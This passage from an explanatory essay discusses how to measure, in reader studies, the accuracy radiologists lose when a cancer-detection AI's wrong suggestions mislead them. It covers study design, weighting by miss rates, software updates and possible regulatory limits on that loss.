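With ten readers and ten missed cancers, a true loss of 20 points could easily be measured as 2 points or 38. Real readers differ in how easily they are misled, so the margin of error for ten readers would be even wider. Ten readers with 40 missed cancers would measure the loss more precisely than any number of readers with ten missed cancers.

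Overall results also dilute the loss in accuracy caused by wrong AI suggestions. In this test, a 5-point gain in detection on the 90 cancers the AI flagged would outweigh even a 40-point loss on the ten it missed.

This problem gets worse as AI improves. A system that detects 98% of cancers would miss only two in a set of 100, too few for any study to estimate the loss.

### What a fuller test would include

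A fuller test would use a cross-over design, in which readers interpret the same cases with and without AI, in balanced order. They would use the display that the company intends to sell, since a different display could change the loss of accuracy. Some readers would also read some cases twice without AI, to show how often their answers change even without it.

The researchers would settle the reference diagnoses and save the AI's output before anyone starts reading. They would report readers' accuracy separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong, and would separate false negatives from false positives. For grades and percentages, the results should also show how far off the AI was.

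#### Finding enough AI errors

Collecting AI errors is relatively easy, because running software on archived images costs little compared with paying readers. If the AI detects 90% of cancers, a company would need about 400 known cancers to find 40 that the AI misses. Readers would then interpret those 40 cases and a selection of others.

A company should take all the AI's errors from consecutive cases at several hospitals, or a random sample of them, so that it can't choose the easiest ones. The archive should also include cancers diagnosed between screening rounds. Otherwise, every cancer in the set would be one that somebody had seen on a mammogram, and unaided readers would probably do better on them than on AI misses in general.

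Testing readers on cases chosen because the AI got them wrong seems to conflict with the FDA's advice against choosing cases by the software's performance. One solution is to use two sets of cases. A representative set would measure the overall benefit, as it does now, and a supplementary set of AI errors would measure how much accuracy readers lose when the AI is wrong. The company would report the two results separately rather than simply pooling them.

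Readers may behave differently if the AI is wrong unusually often. To keep the usual 10% miss rate among cancers, a test with 40 AI misses would also need 360 cancers that the AI flagged, which is a lot for one person to read. The company could divide the cases among 100 readers, so that each reads four missed cancers and 36 flagged ones, along with healthy cases. Ten people would still read each missed cancer, so the margin of error would be about the same as for ten readers who read all 40, but the test would need ten times as many people. For many products, it is more realistic to include somewhat more AI errors than usual and not tell readers how many to expect.

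#### Setting a limit on the loss

The company should state the largest acceptable loss before the study begins. To pass, it would have to show that the whole 95% confidence interval for the loss, not just the estimate, lies below that limit.

At present, a test with few AI errors produces no evidence of harm, but with a limit the product would probably fail such a test. Suppose the limit is 20 points and the true loss averages 10, with no loss on half the cancers the AI missed and 20 points on the rest. By the same method as in the table, the product would pass a ten-reader study about a quarter of the time with ten missed cancers and more than three-quarters of the time with 40. Companies would therefore have a reason to collect more AI errors for their tests.

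#### Adjusting the results to ordinary practice

A test set with a higher rate of AI errors than clinical use makes the product look worse than it would be in practice. Suppose the AI misses 40 of the 100 cancers in a test, and readers' sensitivity rises by 6 percentage points on the cancers it flags but falls by 20 points on those it misses. Their overall sensitivity in the test would then fall by 4.4 points.

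| AI miss rate | Change in overall sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 40% (as in the test) | −4.4 points |
| 25% | −0.5 points |
| 20% | +0.8 points |
| 10% | +3.4 points |

The company should therefore weight the gain and the loss by the AI's expected miss rate, and ideally show the result for a range of rates. It should do the same for healthy patients, using the AI's false positive rate.

The final step is to adjust for how common the disease is. If 8 in every 1,000 women have cancer, a 3.4-point rise in sensitivity means about one more cancer found for every 3,700 women screened. This adjustment corrects the proportions but not any change in how readers respond to the AI.

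#### Repeating the test after software updates

A set of errors goes out of date when the software changes. A new version might correctly flag 30 of the 40 cancers that the old one missed, and miss others that the old one caught. The original set would then contain only ten of the new version's misses, all of them cancers that the old version also missed. To measure the loss of accuracy that the new version's errors cause, testers need a set of those errors. The FDA already encourages companies to use newly acquired test cases when they have retrained an algorithm.

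Repeating a full reader study after every minor update would be expensive. A company could first run the new version on a large archive and compare its errors with those of the old version. If the errors, the display and the threshold for a mark have barely changed, there is less need to repeat the test with readers. But if the software has become much more accurate, the test is worth repeating, because readers may come to rely on the software more.

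The FDA could already accommodate this through a predetermined change control plan, in which a company describes future changes and how it will test them. The company can then make those changes without a new application each time. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency suggested such plans when it rejected the Harrison.ai petition. The Federal Register's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026) establishes a device type with these plans, though for software that makes measurements, not software that detects disease. A plan for detection software could specify which changes require a new reader study.

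Monitoring after sale would also help. The editorials on the British mammography experiment called for regular local testing, and the American College of Radiology wants companies to take part in a national registry that compares the performance of AI products across sites. Such a registry could show that a product has started to make more errors. To show whether those errors make readers less accurate, it would also need to record what readers thought before they saw the AI's output.

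### Should the loss have its own limit?

Regulators could require companies to report how often wrong suggestions make readers miss disease they would have found alone, without setting a limit on it. The argument for a separate limit has four premises: that these misses happen, that an overall improvement can hide them, that they matter even when the overall result is good, and that a limit would reduce the harm without being too burdensome.

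Experiments provide good evidence that wrong suggestions can mislead readers, although the loss of accuracy varies widely and nobody has measured it directly in a screening programme. An overall improvement can hide this loss as a matter of arithmetic. The other two premises are more open to dispute.

A hidden loss matters mainly because AI error rates vary. For example, two hypothetical products might raise overall sensitivity by the same amount in a test where the AI misses 10% of cancers.

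| | Gain on flagged cancers | Loss on missed cancers | Change at a 10% miss rate | Change at a 25% miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 4 points | 6 points | +3.0 points | +1.5 points |
| Product B | 7 points | 33 points | +3.0 points | −3.0 points |

These products would get the same result in an ordinary test. But at a hospital where the AI misses a quarter of cancers, perhaps because the scanners or patients are different, product A still helps while product B does harm. Product B is also more dangerous if a faulty update makes the AI worse, since its readers are less likely to catch the additional misses.

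The weakest premise is that a limit would reduce harm enough to justify its drawbacks. A limit would require larger studies and could keep useful products off the market.

#### Any useful adviser does some harm

An AI can help readers only if it sometimes changes their minds, and they can't always tell when it is wrong. A product whose wrong suggestions caused no loss of accuracy might be one that readers ignored. The veterinary radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's output came close to ignoring it, since they rarely changed their answers.

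This objection is sound only against a limit of zero. A higher limit would still allow an AI that readers use selectively. Readers can vary in how well they tell right suggestions from wrong ones, and those in the lung pathology trial adopted right suggestions much more often than wrong ones.

#### Tests with many errors change readers' behaviour

Readers who keep seeing the AI fail may become more careful than they would be at work, and then the test understates the loss of accuracy. The opposite can also happen, as in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, and some readers don't notice the errors.

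The measured loss of accuracy is not a reliable estimate of the loss in practice, because it could be too high or too low, and no simple correction will fix that. This matters less when a regulator compares two products, or two versions of one product, under the same conditions. Researchers can also check whether the loss shrinks during a session, which would suggest that readers are learning to distrust the AI.

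#### Patients need the best overall result

Patients can't know in advance whether the AI will be wrong about them, so before the reading they should want the highest chance of a correct diagnosis. A limit on the loss could reduce that chance. Suppose product C raises readers' sensitivity by 10 points on cancers the AI flags and lowers it by 33 points on cancers the AI misses. If the AI misses 10% of cancers, C raises overall sensitivity by 5.7 points, almost twice as much as product A. A fixed limit of 20 points would allow A and ban C, and readers would find almost three fewer cancers in every 100 with A than with C.

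Doctors prescribe drugs that harm some patients if the drugs help many more, so they do not usually treat causing a new error as worse than failing to prevent an old one. In the Paige study, rejecting the software because of the 12 new misses would have meant giving up the 213 corrections.

This objection is largely right, and it counts against any fixed limit. It does not remove the need to measure the loss, because without it nobody can work out the overall result at a different error rate. It also suggests a better kind of limit, one that depends on the gain. Rearranging the break-even formula gives the largest loss that still leaves readers no worse off:

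largest acceptable loss = gain × (1 − *m*) / *m*

Here *m* is the highest miss rate the AI could plausibly have where people will use it. If that rate is 25%, the largest acceptable loss is 12 points for product A, 21 for B and 30 for C, so only A passes. If the company can show that the rate will stay below 20%, the limit rises to 28 points for B and 40 for C, so C also passes but B still fails. A cautious regulator would use the low end of the confidence interval for the gain and the high end for the loss.

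An AI that helps on average can still harm a particular group. If it misses most cancers in women who have had breast surgery, for example, those women bear most of the harm and get little of the benefit. Doctors know who has had surgery, so the company can repeat the calculation for that group and, if the AI does more harm than good, tell hospitals to turn it off for those patients. This does not work when nobody can identify the group before the diagnosis, as with patients who have a rare type of tumour.
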